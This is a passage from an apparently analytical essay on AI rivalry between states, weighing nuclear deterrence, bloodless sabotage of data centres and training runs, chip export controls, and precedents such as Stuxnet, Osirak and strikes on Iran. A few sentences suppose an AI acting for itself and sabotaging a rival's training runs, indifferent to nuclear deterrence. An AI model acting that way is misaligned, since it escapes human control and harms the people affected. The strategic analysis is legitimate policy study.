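B won't necessarily retaliate for every attack, though. In June 2025, Ukraine used drones it had smuggled into Russia to attack strategic bombers at their bases. Kritik Bakis points out in *The Strange Defeat of Nuclear Deterrence* that Moscow had long insisted a conventional attack on its strategic forces could provoke a nuclear response, and that this didn't stop Ukraine. Russia didn't respond with nuclear weapons. But it lost only some of its bombers and kept its missiles and submarines, so this is poor evidence of what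 a country would do if it thought it was losing everything.

Fearon compares contests between nuclear powers to auctions in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, so the side that cares more can prevail even if it is weaker. An attack limited to B's data centres would start such a contest. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the paper that proposed MAIM, distinguishes a full "strategic monopoly" from weapons that give sweeping advantages but leave the other side's nuclear deterrent intact. A frontrunner with only such weapons would have to guess how much risk of nuclear war B would accept to keep its AI.

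### How much damage a leader would accept

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, say that the United States might win an all-out war with China but isn't willing to risk losing a major American city. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) suggests that even a low probability of one weapon surviving could deter an attack. If leaders think this way, no method in the table above would tempt them, except possibly the one that works 99% of the time.

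But leaders have accepted nuclear risks before. Theodore Sorensen, an adviser to President Kennedy, recalled that Kennedy put the chance of war during the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and even. Kennedy was trying to remove missiles from Cuba while limiting the risk, which is easier to justify than starting a war. Still, the crisis makes it hard to believe that no leader would ever risk losing a city.

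In the main case of the two-country model, A gains from war if its losses are below 4 out of total stakes of 10. Suppose each surviving warhead destroys one of A's cities, A's leaders count each city as a loss of 1, and A loses nothing else in the war. If A has a 99% chance of stopping each warhead, its expected loss is 6, so it keeps the peace. At 99.9%, its expected loss is 0.6, so it attacks, despite a 45% chance of losing at least one city.

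Even with the 5% chance that all 600 warheads survive and destroy A, attacking is still A's better option in the model unless its leaders think their country's destruction would be almost seven times as bad as losing everything A and B are competing for. Many people would think it was at least that bad. A leader who expected B to conquer or kill everyone in A if B caught up might disagree, and so might attack despite the risk.

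A company that attacked B on its own would risk nuclear retaliation against its home country's cities, so that country's government would have a strong reason to stop it. An AI acting for itself might not care about cities, in which case nuclear weapons would deter it only if it still depended on the people, power stations and data centres that B could destroy.

### Signs that deterrence is failing

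Deterrence would be seriously weakened if A's navy could track every one of B's missile submarines for months, or if A's defences could stop a large, realistic salvo that included decoys. Either capability would be the clearest evidence of this, but A would try to keep the tracking secret and might never test its defences on a realistic scale.

Outsiders could more easily see how B behaved. Horowitz (2026) argues in the *Texas National Security Review* that governments with less confidence in their second-strike forces are more likely to adopt AI in ways that could make a conflict escalate at machine speed. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, expect states that are losing their deterrent to take high-risk steps to keep it. B might give computers more control over launches, let junior commanders fire without orders, or plan to launch as soon as it detects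 an attack. It might also build many more warheads.

These signs would show that B was afraid, but not that it had good reason to be. Russia, for example, began work on weapons like Poseidon although American missile defences couldn't stop a large Russian attack. A's behaviour might be more informative. If its leaders started making demands about who governed B and ignoring nuclear warnings they used to take seriously, it would probably be because they believed they could escape retaliation.

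If A found a flaw in B's command system that B didn't know about, there might be no visible sign of the discovery, so B would see no reason to change anything. A would have a reason to act quickly, since B could repair the flaw as soon as it learned of it.

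## Whether low-casualty means make disarmament more likely

An attack on B's command system might disable its nuclear weapons, and a cyberattack might stop its AI programme, both without killing anyone. According to the threshold hypothesis, governments are more likely to attack when few people would die, because such attacks are easier to justify morally and politically and less likely to provoke retaliation. *Armed UAV in Conflict Escalation and Inter-State Crisis* (2023), published by UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, raises this concern about armed drones, which may lower the political threshold for using force by making it look less risky to the state that uses them.

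The two-country model gives a sense of how large the effect could be. In its main case, A attacks if its expected losses from attacking are below 4. Suppose A would lose 10 if B retaliated, as much as everything the two countries are competing for, and another 3 from the deaths, condemnation and lost allies that a conventional attack would bring. A would then attack only if it put the chance of retaliation below 10%. If a bloodless attack cut the other losses to 0.5, A would attack if it put the chance below 35%. These numbers are invented, but they show that A could become much more willing to attack even if B was no less likely to retaliate.

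"Low-casualty" weapons might make A more likely to disarm B for four different reasons. An attack might spare B's people, which would weaken moral objections and perhaps B's desire for revenge. It might spare A's soldiers, which would give A's voters less reason to object. A might be able to deny responsibility. Or the damage might be reversible, so A could offer to undo it. An attack can have one of these properties without the others. For example, a drone strike spares the attacker's pilots but can still kill many civilians.

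### From a spoiled training run to missiles that won't launch

At the mild end, A could secretly degrade a training run. B's new model would then turn out worse than expected, and B might blame its own engineers. A could also cut off a data centre's power or destroy the building while it was nearly empty. At the severe end, A could disable B's weapons without harming their crews.

IAPS ranks ways of sabotaging an AI programme by severity, placing the repeated assassination of leading researchers above covert sabotage of data centres and below missile strikes on them. Assassinating ten researchers might kill fewer people than a missile strike, but few governments would regard it as mild, so the number of deaths is only a rough guide to how severe an attack will seem to its victim.

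Both IAPS and *Superintelligence Strategy* suggest building data centres far from cities. IAPS reasons that rivals could then sabotage them with less loss of life and less risk of escalation. If the threshold hypothesis is right, this would also make sabotage more likely. Supporters of MAIM can accept that, since they want the threat of sabotage to be believable, but a country that mainly wants to keep its data centres running might not.

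### Sparing the attacker's own soldiers

Most of the evidence on this version comes from studies of drones. In *Drones and Support for the Use of Force*, Walsh and Schulzke (2018) showed Americans a mock news story about a planned attack on al Qaeda bases in Yemen. They randomly varied whether the story said the United States would use drones, piloted aircraft or ground troops. They ran the experiment on a representative sample of 1,000 adults and on 1,202 people recruited online.

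In the representative sample, the odds that a respondent gave the attack the strongest support were 28% lower if it used ground troops rather than drones. Respondents expected more American casualties from a ground attack, but they thought ground troops, drones and piloted aircraft were about equally likely to succeed and to kill civilians. Support did not clearly differ between drones and piloted aircraft. Walsh and Schulzke think this is because the United States has lost so few pilots in recent wars that Americans already see air strikes as safe.

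They also tested whether drones make people careless about going to war. In another experiment, respondents read about an American plan to help Iraqi troops hold a bridge against militants, and half also read that alternatives, such as sending the Iraqis weapons, would probably work. Reading this reduced support for drone strikes, air strikes and ground attacks by similar amounts, which suggests that people offered a drone strike still considered the alternatives.

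Even the modest preference for drones over ground troops may come from the way the experiment described the choice, because people who read that a government is sending drones may draw conclusions about how dangerous the mission is. In *The Costs of Conflict and Support for the Use of Force*, McDonald and Walsh (2020) ran three new experiments in which the weather determined whether the attack used drones or ground troops, and support no longer differed between the two. Walsh also worked on the earlier study, whose result these experiments substantially weaken.

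But governments decide whether to attack, and these survey experiments didn't measure what officials think. The United States has carried out hundreds of drone strikes in Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia, and it very probably wouldn't have sent soldiers on hundreds of raids there instead. Some of the strikes might have gone ahead with piloted aircraft. Still, the record supports the hypothesis more than the experiments do, perhaps because officials worry about casualties more than voters do.

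A government's threats can be less convincing when it puts none of its own people at risk. Military Times' *Will the rise of drone warfare unintentionally drag the world into more conflicts?* (2019) describes wargames in which some players chose a crewed bomber over a similar uncrewed one because it showed that they had "skin in the game". A frontrunner trying to frighten a rival into giving up its AI might therefore want to put some of its own people in danger, but it would not need to if it could switch off the rival's data centres.

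### Sparing the target's people

Public support for an attack seems to fall more over civilian deaths on the other side than over the attacker's own military casualties. Lawfare describes an earlier experiment by Walsh in which some respondents read about a raid that would cause about 25 American military casualties, while others read about a drone strike that would kill civilians or one that was unlikely to succeed. The prospect of civilian deaths reduced support the most. In an abstract reposted by beSpacific, Walsh argues that precision weapons raise people's expectations and so make them less tolerant of civilian deaths. A frontrunner might therefore win support easily for a bloodless attack, but could lose it quickly if a cyberattack on a data centre also cut the power to a hospital.

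An attack that spares B's people might also make B less likely to retaliate. *Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg 2022) begins with two incidents from 2015. In October, Turkey shot down a Russian drone, and Russia publicly ignored it. A month later, Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels in Syria.

To test whether the crew made the difference, Lin-Greenberg ran seven wargames with 28 people who had military experience. Each team had half an hour to plan a response after a fictional country shot down an American reconnaissance aircraft. The aircraft was a drone for four of the teams and carried four people, all of whom died, for the other three. None of the teams that lost a drone proposed military strikes, and all three that lost a crew did. If three of the seven teams would have proposed strikes whichever aircraft they lost, there was a one in 35 chance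 that all three would end up in the crewed group.

Seven games is a tiny sample, so Lin-Greenberg also surveyed 158 American officers. They too preferred milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot was captured or rescued. Similarly, a 2019 study by Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider found Americans less willing to support retaliation with force for a cyberattack than for a conventional attack with similar effects.

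Lin-Greenberg's players were in the position of B, which has just lost equipment but no people, though his work is usually cited as evidence about attackers who use drones. If victims respond mildly to such losses, attackers have less to fear. In another wargame he reports, players were more willing to shoot down a rival's aircraft when it was a drone, which is probably the most direct experimental support for the threshold hypothesis. MIT SHASS's *How drones are altering contemporary warfare* quotes him as saying that drones "create new rungs on the escalation ladder". Overall, there may be more attacks, but fewer of them lead to wider fighting.

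Yet the players were calm partly because the drone wasn't worth much. One called the Predator "a mostly disposable asset". An officer on the same team said that if they had lost an extremely sensitive aircraft, they could have sent in special forces or bombed the wreckage. Lin-Greenberg expects stronger responses if repeated losses seriously weaken a country's ability to fight, and a disarming attack would do that.

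### Stuxnet and deniability

The best-documented bloodless attack on a weapons programme is the Stuxnet worm, which damaged uranium centrifuges at Natanz in Iran around 2009. NUPI, the Norwegian Institute of International Affairs, attributes it mainly to the United States and Israel, and NTI, a nuclear security organization, says it was meant to slow or stop Iranian enrichment. David Sanger of *The New York Times* reported in 2012 that American officials also hoped to dissuade Israel from bombing the plant. If so, Stuxnet was partly a substitute for a deadlier attack. The threshold hypothesis tends to leave out this kind of substitution, which can reduce total deaths even if low-casualty means make attacks more frequent.

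Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010) used international inspectors' reports to estimate the damage from Stuxnet in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010, when it had installed at most 8,692. The centrifuge model was unreliable, and officials told them that up to 10% could fail in an ordinary year. Stuxnet may therefore have caused about a year's worth of breakdowns within a few months. Output of enriched uranium rose significantly over the same period but stayed far below what the machines should have produced.

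Other researchers think Stuxnet achieved even less. Barzashka (2013), in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?*, calls the evidence of damage circumstantial and argues that the attack may have helped Iran on balance. The Cato Institute notes that Iran's stock of low-enriched uranium grew from 839 kilograms in 2008 to 8,271 in 2013. Iran agreed to freeze parts of its nuclear programme in November 2013, after negotiations.

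Iran's leaders played down the attack. President Ahmadinejad said it had caused problems for "a limited number of our centrifuges", and another official claimed that Iran had stopped the virus before it did any harm. Deniability meant that the attackers didn't have to defend what they had done and Iran's leaders didn't have to respond to an attack they said had largely failed. Lin-Greenberg similarly argues that a government can hide the loss of a drone more easily than the death or capture of a crew.

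In 2012 and 2013, Iranian hackers disrupted the websites of large American banks. Many American officials saw the attacks as a response to Stuxnet and to sanctions. Albright and colleagues had warned in 2010 that hostile countries might feel justified in using similar software against American power grids.

Lindsay's article on Stuxnet and the limits of cyber warfare concludes that cyberattacks are most attractive when deterrence is intact. On this view, a government uses cyberattacks, and keeps them small, because the risk of retaliation rules out anything bigger. Stuxnet is good evidence that governments will choose deniable sabotage over open attack, but much weaker evidence on whether they would use the same methods to disarm a rival completely.

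An AI frontrunner would also find it harder to deny an attack. B might blame a single failed training run on a bug, but if all its data centres failed in the same week and only one country had superintelligence, B would have little doubt about who was responsible. A would also have to give up denying the attack if it wanted to use it to make demands.

### Damage that the attacker could undo

Reversible methods seem to be the least studied, and there are no comparable experiments on them. They are attractive because A could lock B's computers, offer to unlock them once the two sides reached an agreement, and claim to have done no lasting harm.

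But the effect of reversible damage depends heavily on who can reverse it. If B can, A gains only a delay, as with the centrifuges Iran replaced, though a few months might still be valuable to a frontrunner that needed time to extend its lead. If only A can reverse the damage, the commitment problem returns, and B would see the damage as much like permanent damage.

### When the target expects to lose its independence

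All the evidence so far comes from attacks that left the target's independence intact. IAPS argues that most countries treat their sovereignty as their highest priority and will take large risks to protect it. If so, B might react to a bloodless disarmament as it would to an invasion. B's leaders fear what A will be able to do to them afterwards, and A will be able to do the same things whether the attack killed nobody or 100,000 people.

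This is a strong argument because it accepts the drone results and explains why they might not apply here. The officers in Lin-Greenberg's games weren't willing to start a war over a Predator drone, but they weren't facing a demand to accept foreign control of their country. IAPS adds that AI infrastructure is so closely tied to economic and military power that a rival could see an attack on it as more escalatory than the attacker intended.

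Countries don't always fight for their independence, though. Denmark surrendered to Germany within hours in April 1940, when resistance looked hopeless. Finland had gone to war the previous winter rather than give the Soviet Union the territory it demanded. A government's response seems to depend partly on whether it has anything left to fight with, so how completely an attack disarms a country may matter more than how many people it kills.

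### A night when every missile fails

Suppose A disables all of B's missiles overnight without hurting anyone. B's crews discover the problem during a routine check, and A says nothing.

B's leaders might suspect a technical fault until their commanders compared reports and found that silos, trucks and submarines had all failed at once, which doesn't happen by accident. The leaders wouldn't know whether the damage was permanent or whether A was about to invade. They would still have bombers, an army and hackers, and might want to use them before these failed too.

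On the other hand, if B sent a few bombers against A, whose missiles all still work, B would probably be destroyed. B's leaders would have good reason to hide their missiles' failure, try to repair them and find out what A wanted. They could hide it because nobody would have died. If A had killed 50,000 soldiers, B's government would be under enormous pressure to respond at once. So the absence of deaths could make retaliation less likely even in this extreme case, though the main reason for B to hold back would be that it couldn't gain anything by retaliating.

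Now suppose that 30 of B's 600 single-warhead missiles still work. B can destroy A's largest cities, but its leaders expect to lose this ability within hours. They would probably not be reassured that nobody had died yet. IAPS considers a partial failure like this the more likely outcome. It discusses a speculative attack in which tiny drones jam missile launch mechanisms, and thinks this attack could leave B with dozens of warheads, which B would probably launch.

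In A, by contrast, the president could call the operation the most humane disarmament in history, and opponents would have no victims to point to. But A would still have to use its success to win concessions from B. If it demanded that B close its AI laboratories and B refused, A would have to start hurting people or back down. A government attracted by the bloodless first step might not have considered the harm that later steps could involve.

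### How far the drone findings carry over

The evidence best supports the claim that sparing the target's people makes disarmament more likely. Expected civilian deaths reduce public support for an attack, and military officers respond less aggressively when they lose only a machine. The evidence that sparing one's own soldiers increases public support is weaker, since the effect vanished in the later experiments. American drone policy suggests, however, that sparing soldiers influences officials. Stuxnet makes it plausible that deniability motivates limited sabotage. We can still only guess whether reversibility matters.

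These findings probably apply fairly well to covert sabotage of an AI programme, which resembles Stuxnet in scale and leaves the target's army and deterrent intact. They apply much less well to disarming a great power. Most of Walsh and Schulzke's scenarios involved terrorists or militants, and Americans were less willing to support attacks on foreign states. Nearly all the respondents and players were American, and Military Times asks whether Chinese or Russian officers would react the same way to losing a drone.

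The effect on the attacker carries over best. A's leaders and voters would probably object less to an attack that killed nobody, whatever it meant for B, and they might wrongly assume that B would see it the same way. In the example at the start of this section, A would launch a bloodless attack if it estimated a 15% chance of retaliation. If the true chance was 50%, A's expected loss would be 5.5, well above its limit of 4.

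Low-casualty means could also allow more kinds of frontrunner to attack. A company or an AI acting alone probably couldn't fight a conventional war, but it might be able to sabotage a rival's training runs.

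## Coercive nonproliferation and how long its effects last

A frontrunner that wanted to stop a rival's AI programme without fighting a war could start by cutting off the rival's supply of advanced chips. If that failed, it could add economic sanctions, then demand that the rival admit inspectors by a deadline, and finally bomb or sabotage a few sites. The United States and its allies have used measures of all these kinds against nuclear programmes. These measures delayed programmes more often than they ended them, so their value to an AI frontrunner depends largely on what it could do with the extra time.

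### Why a threat also needs a promise

An ultimatum is a form of what the economist Thomas Schelling called compellence in his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*. Compellence uses a threat to make someone act, whereas deterrence uses one to keep them from acting. Schelling thought compellence was usually harder than deterrence. A deterrent threat can stay in place for decades, but a compellent threat needs a deadline, or its target will keep stalling. The target also has to give in visibly, which is humiliating.

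Schelling stressed that a threat has to come with an assurance. A man facing a gun has no reason to hand over his wallet if he expects the robber to shoot him anyway. Likewise, B has little reason to give up its AI if it expects A to come back with more demands.

Suppose B would lose 3 units of value by giving up AI, 6 if A attacked, and another 5 if A made later demands after B complied. If B is sure that A will attack unless it complies, it gives in only if it puts the chance of later demands below 60%. If B thinks there is a 30% chance that A is bluffing, it gives in only if it puts the chance of later demands below 24%. A can threaten something worse, but giving in would still leave B weaker and make A's next demand easier to enforce.

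In *Goliath's Curse* (2010), the political scientist Todd Sechser argues that very strong states often fail to coerce weak ones partly because the weak state expects more demands and resists early to discourage them. A frontrunner with a decisive advantage would have this problem in an extreme form, because it would be asking B to give up the technology B would need to resist the next demand. Libya gave up its nuclear programme in 2003, and NATO air strikes helped rebels overthrow its government in 2011. North Korea has cited Libya's example as a reason to keep its own weapons.

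### Cutting off the chips

Export controls avoid this problem because A doesn't need B to agree to anything. Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the machines that make them, though it has changed the rules several times. The Cairo Review's critical account, *A Costly Illusion of Control*, describes how an early interest in preventing the misuse of advanced AI turned in 2021 and 2022 into concern that China might reach AGI first and use it to gain "unspecified advantages".

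The controls have greatly limited China's computing power. Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) cites an analysis of chipmakers' plans which found that Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, would produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. RAND's *Full Stack* (2025) reports that the shortage forces Chinese companies to choose between improving their models now and preparing for longer sanctions.

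The controls' effect on Chinese models is much less clear, since the best are still only several months behind. Anthropic attributes this to talented researchers, distillation and gaps in the controls. American prosecutors have charged three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro, with diverting $2.5 billion of servers to China. Renting banned chips abroad is legal, because the law covers chip sales but not remote use. In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369–22 to close this gap, but by May the Senate had not passed the bill.

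Anthropic's paper describes two scenarios for 2028. If the United States closes the gaps and stops distillation, its models are 12 to 24 months ahead and the lead is growing, so China has no equivalent of a new American model until 2029 or 2030. If it doesn't, Chinese models are a few months behind, and China may gain more from them by putting them to use faster. Anthropic favours talks with China on AI safety and thinks they would go best if America had a large lead. The paper doesn't propose using force.

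The first scenario assumes that an advantage in computing power compounds, because laboratories with more chips can run more experiments and so find better algorithms. This is plausible, but it does not explain how Chinese laboratories have stayed so close with far fewer chips, unless they have done so almost entirely through copying and smuggling. Anthropic also competes with those laboratories and would benefit from the rules it recommends. RAND expects China to remain at least a close second.

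If Anthropic is right, export controls would make the United States' lead last longer, which would weaken its government's reason to attack. They might also give the United States a decisive advantage it would never otherwise have had.

### What sanctions did to nuclear programmes

In *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014), Nicholas Miller argues that sanctions work mainly by deterring countries from starting nuclear weapons programmes. In the late 1970s Congress passed laws that made the threat of American sanctions against would-be nuclear powers much more credible. Since then, sanctions have mostly failed to stop programmes already under way, but countries that depended heavily on the United States mostly didn't start one, because they expected to lose American trade and aid if they did. The countries that went ahead anyway, such as North Korea, had the least to lose,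 so judging sanctions by the cases where they were imposed makes them look less effective than they are.

By this reasoning, a threat to withhold chips would most affect countries that depend on American technology and have no frontier AI programme yet. China started its programme long ago and is spending heavily to become less dependent on that technology.

Sanctions helped produce the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. American officials estimated that it lengthened the time Iran would need to make enough material for one bomb from two or three months to about a year. The agreement kept Iran further from a bomb while both sides observed it, but the United States proved the less reliable party, withdrawing in 2018 when inspectors were still reporting that Iran was complying. By 2021 Iran was enriching uranium to 60%, close to weapons grade.

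### When states attack nuclear programmes

In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps studied attacks on nuclear programmes from 1941 to 2000, including attacks that governments seriously considered but didn't carry out. Governments were more likely to attack or consider attacking countries that they had already fought, that were highly autocratic, or that had very different foreign policy interests from their own. The likely downsides of an attack seemed to matter less.

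All three conditions hold for the United States and China, which fought each other in Korea. But the study groups attacks that governments only considered with those they carried out, so it is better evidence about when governments are tempted to attack than about what they end up doing. All the attacks carried out were on countries without nuclear weapons.

*Superintelligence Strategy* cites the American debate in 1963 and 1964 about attacking China's nuclear programme as a precedent for the preventive action that states might take against each other's AI projects. William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson describe the debate in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (2000). In July 1963 President Kennedy told his envoy in Moscow to find out whether the Soviet Union would act against the Chinese programme or accept American action against it. Khrushchev wasn't interested. Robert Johnson,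 a State Department planner, then argued that a Chinese bomb would not change the balance of power enough to justify the political damage from an attack, and that even a successful attack would delay the programme by only a few years. In September 1964 President Lyndon Johnson's senior advisers decided against an unprovoked attack, and China tested its first bomb a month later.

The United States had thousands of nuclear weapons at the time and China had none, so this was in some ways a clearer case of a closing lead than the American monopoly of the 1940s. The planner rejected the premise that B would be very dangerous once it caught up. An attack might also have missed the plant that supplied the bomb's fuel. American analysts had expected a plutonium bomb, but China used uranium enriched at a plant the analysts didn't think was ready.

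### Iraq and Syria

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a reactor near Baghdad that Iraq had bought from France. Supporters of the raid credit it with the fact that Iraq had no nuclear weapon when it invaded Kuwait nine years later.

In *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argues that the raid was counterproductive. The reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium for weapons, and both French technicians and international inspectors would have been watching it. Before the attack, Iraq's leaders had drifted towards a weapons option without fully committing to one. Afterwards, Saddam Hussein ordered a secret programme to enrich uranium. Khidhir Hamza, an Iraqi nuclear scientist who later defected, said that it grew from 400 people and $400 million to 7,000 people and $10 billion. He isn't the best witness, since he greatly exaggerated Iraq's weapons capabilities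 in 2002, but other evidence supports his claim that the programme expanded after the raid.

The raid probably denied Iraq one route to a bomb while increasing its determination to find another. Whether the raid sped up the programme overall depends on what Saddam would have done with an intact reactor, especially during his long war with Iran. Inspectors did not find and dismantle most of what Iraq had built until after its defeat in 1991.

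Israel's attack on Syria on 6 September 2007, which destroyed a reactor that North Korea had helped to build in the eastern desert, had a much more lasting effect. There is no good evidence that Syria tried to build another. Syria denied that the site was a reactor and bulldozed the remains, and Israel did not officially acknowledge the attack for more than ten years. But Syria had depended on a single site and foreign help, and four years later it was in a civil war. An AI programme with thousands of researchers and dozens of data centres would have much more left after an attack, as Iraq did in 1981.

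### Iran in 2025 and 2026

Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites and killed several of its nuclear scientists in June 2025. While President Trump was deciding whether to join in, Kimball, Davenport and Countryman (2025) warned in *U.S. Involvement in Israel's Attack on Iran* that American strikes would damage diplomacy and increase the risk of proliferation. On 22 June the United States bombed the enrichment plants at Fordow and Natanz and a complex at Isfahan.

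Official estimates of the delay differed widely. An early report by the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency put it at a few months, while a Pentagon spokesman later said one to two years. Rafael Grossi, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, thought Iran could be enriching some uranium again within months. Some of this disagreement comes from measuring different things, since getting a few centrifuges running takes much less time than rebuilding an industry, and neither is the same as building a bomb. Before the attacks, Iran also had more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, and inspectors could not confirm where it was afterward. A country that still has such material can build a bomb with a small hidden plant.

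The bombing resumed in 2026. Responsible Statecraft, an online magazine critical of American military intervention, writes that six weeks of it left the Pentagon desperately short of munitions it would need in a conflict with China. Because of the second campaign, nobody will find out how long Iran would have taken to recover from the first. If the United States needed to bomb Iran, a far weaker country, twice in about a year, holding back China's AI programme by bombing would be an enormous commitment.

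### The debate about bombing data centres

In August 2026 a report from the think tank CNAS recommended that the United States hold an exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. The report mentions strikes, though its executive summary doesn't. Its author, Jacob Stokes, who worked on national security in the Obama administration, drew a good deal of attention for mentioning them.

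*Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that Stokes describes a "laggard state" that might sabotage the leader's AGI through infiltration or cyberattack, and that he notes data centres "can be bombed with conventional munitions". TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* quotes him calling missiles and bombs the most dangerous option, with the greatest risk of escalation. He wrote that bombing "would cross a major threshold", and his account is closer to a list of options than to a call for war.

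The United States is behind in these passages, so they are better evidence of how a laggard might act than of how a frontrunner might. But 华侨网's *鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议“军事打击”中国数据中心* (2026), a Chinese-language article, reports that Stokes also discussed a preventive strike before China had AGI, which a leader could carry out too. He wanted the Defense Department and the National Security Agency to start determining what intelligence they would need to justify such measures.

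The reaction in China was hostile. *Military strikes on China's data centers?*, an editorial in the Communist Party-run newspaper Global Times, called talk of attacking civilian infrastructure "indistinguishable from terrorism". It also pointed to the think tank's close ties with Washington officials, although 华侨网 notes that a think tank's report isn't government policy. Still, the editorial made a fair point that if one country may bomb another's data centres because they could become dangerous, it could use the same argument to justify bombing chip factories and power grids.

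Critics outside China made related objections. William Hartung, an American arms analyst quoted by 华侨网, thought it extremely reckless to attack data centres over how they might be used in future, and warned of war between two nuclear powers. TechRadar asked how anyone would verify that China had AGI, and whether China would then be justified in bombing American data centres.

The proposed exercise is more modest, and RAND has already run similar ones. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a series in which participants face an imagined AI crisis and a facilitator plays the National Security Advisor. An exercise could force officials to say what they would do a year after an attack, though it can't show whether the attack would work.

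Iran may already have shown that data centres are vulnerable. TechRadar reports that Iranian missiles hit Amazon cloud data centres and knocked some American military capabilities offline. The article mentions this only in passing, without identifying the sites or how long they were out of action, so it is weak evidence of how much delay such attacks cause. An attack by a country that is already being bombed is also little evidence of whether a government would start a war over AI.

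### What a delay of 12 months is worth

In the two-country model, the total stakes are 10, and A expects to hold half of each year's stakes once B catches up next year. A strike that delayed B by a year would let A keep B's half of next year's stakes, which is worth 0.45 today. A would gain from the strike only if it lost less than 0.45 by striking. A strike certain to stop B from ever catching up would be worth 4.5, ten times as much.

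If A's planners think there is a one-in-three chance that the extra year would let A make its lead permanent, the largest acceptable loss rises to 1.8. So most of the case for a limited strike depends on the hope that the delay will make A's lead permanent.

Whether a strike on a rival's AI program would have lasting effects depends on how AI progresses. Suppose countries A and B are level, and a strike stops B's progress for 12 months without slowing A's. If each country's AI research output doubles every six months, A ends the year with four times B's output and keeps that fourfold lead. B still reaches every level A reaches, but a year later.

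The result is different if progress speeds up. Suppose the first doubling takes six months and each later one takes 20% less time than the one before.

| Months after the strike | A's output compared with B's, steady doubling | A's output compared with B's, accelerating |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 4 times | 5 times |
| 18 | 4 times | 9 times |
| 24 | 4 times | 30 times |

B is never more than a year behind in either case, but in the accelerating case A gets much further in that year. If this acceleration continued, A's output would become infinite after 30 months, so a shortage of chips or power, or some physical limit, has to slow it first. Once A slowed, B would start to close the gap and might reach the same limit a year later.

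Compounding therefore gives A an opportunity to make its lead permanent, but only until progress slows. Pimpale estimates that a leader would need two to five years to defeat a nuclear deterrent, which gives some idea of how hard that might be. A one-year lead plus a one-year delay would only just reach the bottom of his range. The calculation also assumes that B doesn't retaliate against A's data centres. If retaliation delayed A by 12 months as well, A would have gained nothing.

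### How quickly a rival could rebuild

Delaying B by even a year might take a very large attack. Suppose the number of AI chips in B doubles every year and A destroys 90% of them in one night. If the factories keep delivering as planned, B is back to its old total in about 11 months. After two years it has 78% of the chips it would have had without the attack, because most of those chips hadn't been made when A attacked.

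B could make up part of the loss by moving chips from ordinary customers to its best laboratory. In a country where several companies were duplicating each other's work, an attack might even lead to a more concentrated programme, as the raid on Osirak seems to have done in Iraq.

A could set B back for longer by attacking repeatedly. If it also destroyed 90% of every new delivery, B would need more than three years to get back to its old total. Attacking the factories would have a similar effect with fewer targets, since only a handful of plants in the world can make advanced AI chips. But attacking factories works best early, when B has few chips, which is also when there is the least evidence that its programme is dangerous. Late in the race, B may already have enough chips to finish. The most important plants are also in Taiwan, and if A is the United States, it depends on them too.

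### What lasting enforcement would take

To stop B for good, A would have to know where B's chips were and what B was doing with them. *Superintelligence Strategy* suggests tracking chip shipments and inventories, building location checks into chips, and verifying that owners have scrapped old ones. It proposes these measures to keep AI from terrorists and small pariah states. They would be much harder to apply to China, which makes some of its own chips and could leave the location checks out.

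So A would also have to control what B's factories could make. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines, which print the finest circuits on chips, and China can't get them. China has many older machines, and Anthropic wants tighter limits on selling and servicing those too. Such limits would hold back Chinese production as long as the United States, the Netherlands, Japan and others kept to them and China failed to develop its own machines. To permanently prevent B from developing its own, A would need inspectors inside B's factories and research institutes.

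The rules would also have to get stricter over time, because the computing power needed for a given level of AI keeps falling as algorithms improve. By contrast, the International Atomic Energy Agency treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched form as roughly enough for a bomb, and that amount changes little from decade to decade. If the computing power needed fell by two-thirds a year, a country limited to a tenth of what a dangerous system requires today could build that system in a little over two years. A would have a better system by then, but that wouldn't help much if the older one could already design biological weapons.

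Inspections in Iraq began in 1991 under the terms that ended a war Iraq had lost, and were backed by severe sanctions. They still broke down in December 1998, less than eight years later. China has more than fifty times as many people as Iraq had then, as well as nuclear weapons. AI could do much of the monitoring, but B would still have to let A's systems into every large computing site and chip factory in the country indefinitely. B would have more reason to refuse this than any other demand short of surrender.

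## What rivals do when they expect to be disarmed

While A is building a decisive lead, B can see much of what A is doing and still has all its weapons. The more certain B is that A will disarm it, the more B will risk to keep A from getting that far ahead. If everyone believes that A is ready to disarm its rivals, A may never get the lead it needs to do so.

The two-country model suggests how much A's reputation could matter. If B is level with A but expects to be left with 5% of the stakes, it gains from any war that costs it less than 3.55 out of 10. If B instead expects A to show restraint and leave it 40%, that limit falls to 0.4. A gets equally far ahead in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from how B expects A to behave.

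### B's options before A's lead is decisive

B could sabotage A's project or steal from it. Katzke and Futerman think this leaves A with a dilemma. If spies can get into the project, B can copy A's research and keep pace. If A keeps the spies out, B may decide that only force can stop A. Extreme security might also make force more effective, because A would have to concentrate its researchers and chips in a few guarded places that B could destroy in one attack.

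They think A can race to superintelligence without a serious risk of war in only three cases. In the first, B doesn't understand what superintelligence could do, but then B wouldn't be racing and A would have little reason to hurry. In the second, A hides its progress, which is unlikely to work because so large a project needs conspicuous amounts of power, hardware and staff. In the third, B thinks it might win, but then the race must be so close that A has no time to spare for safety.

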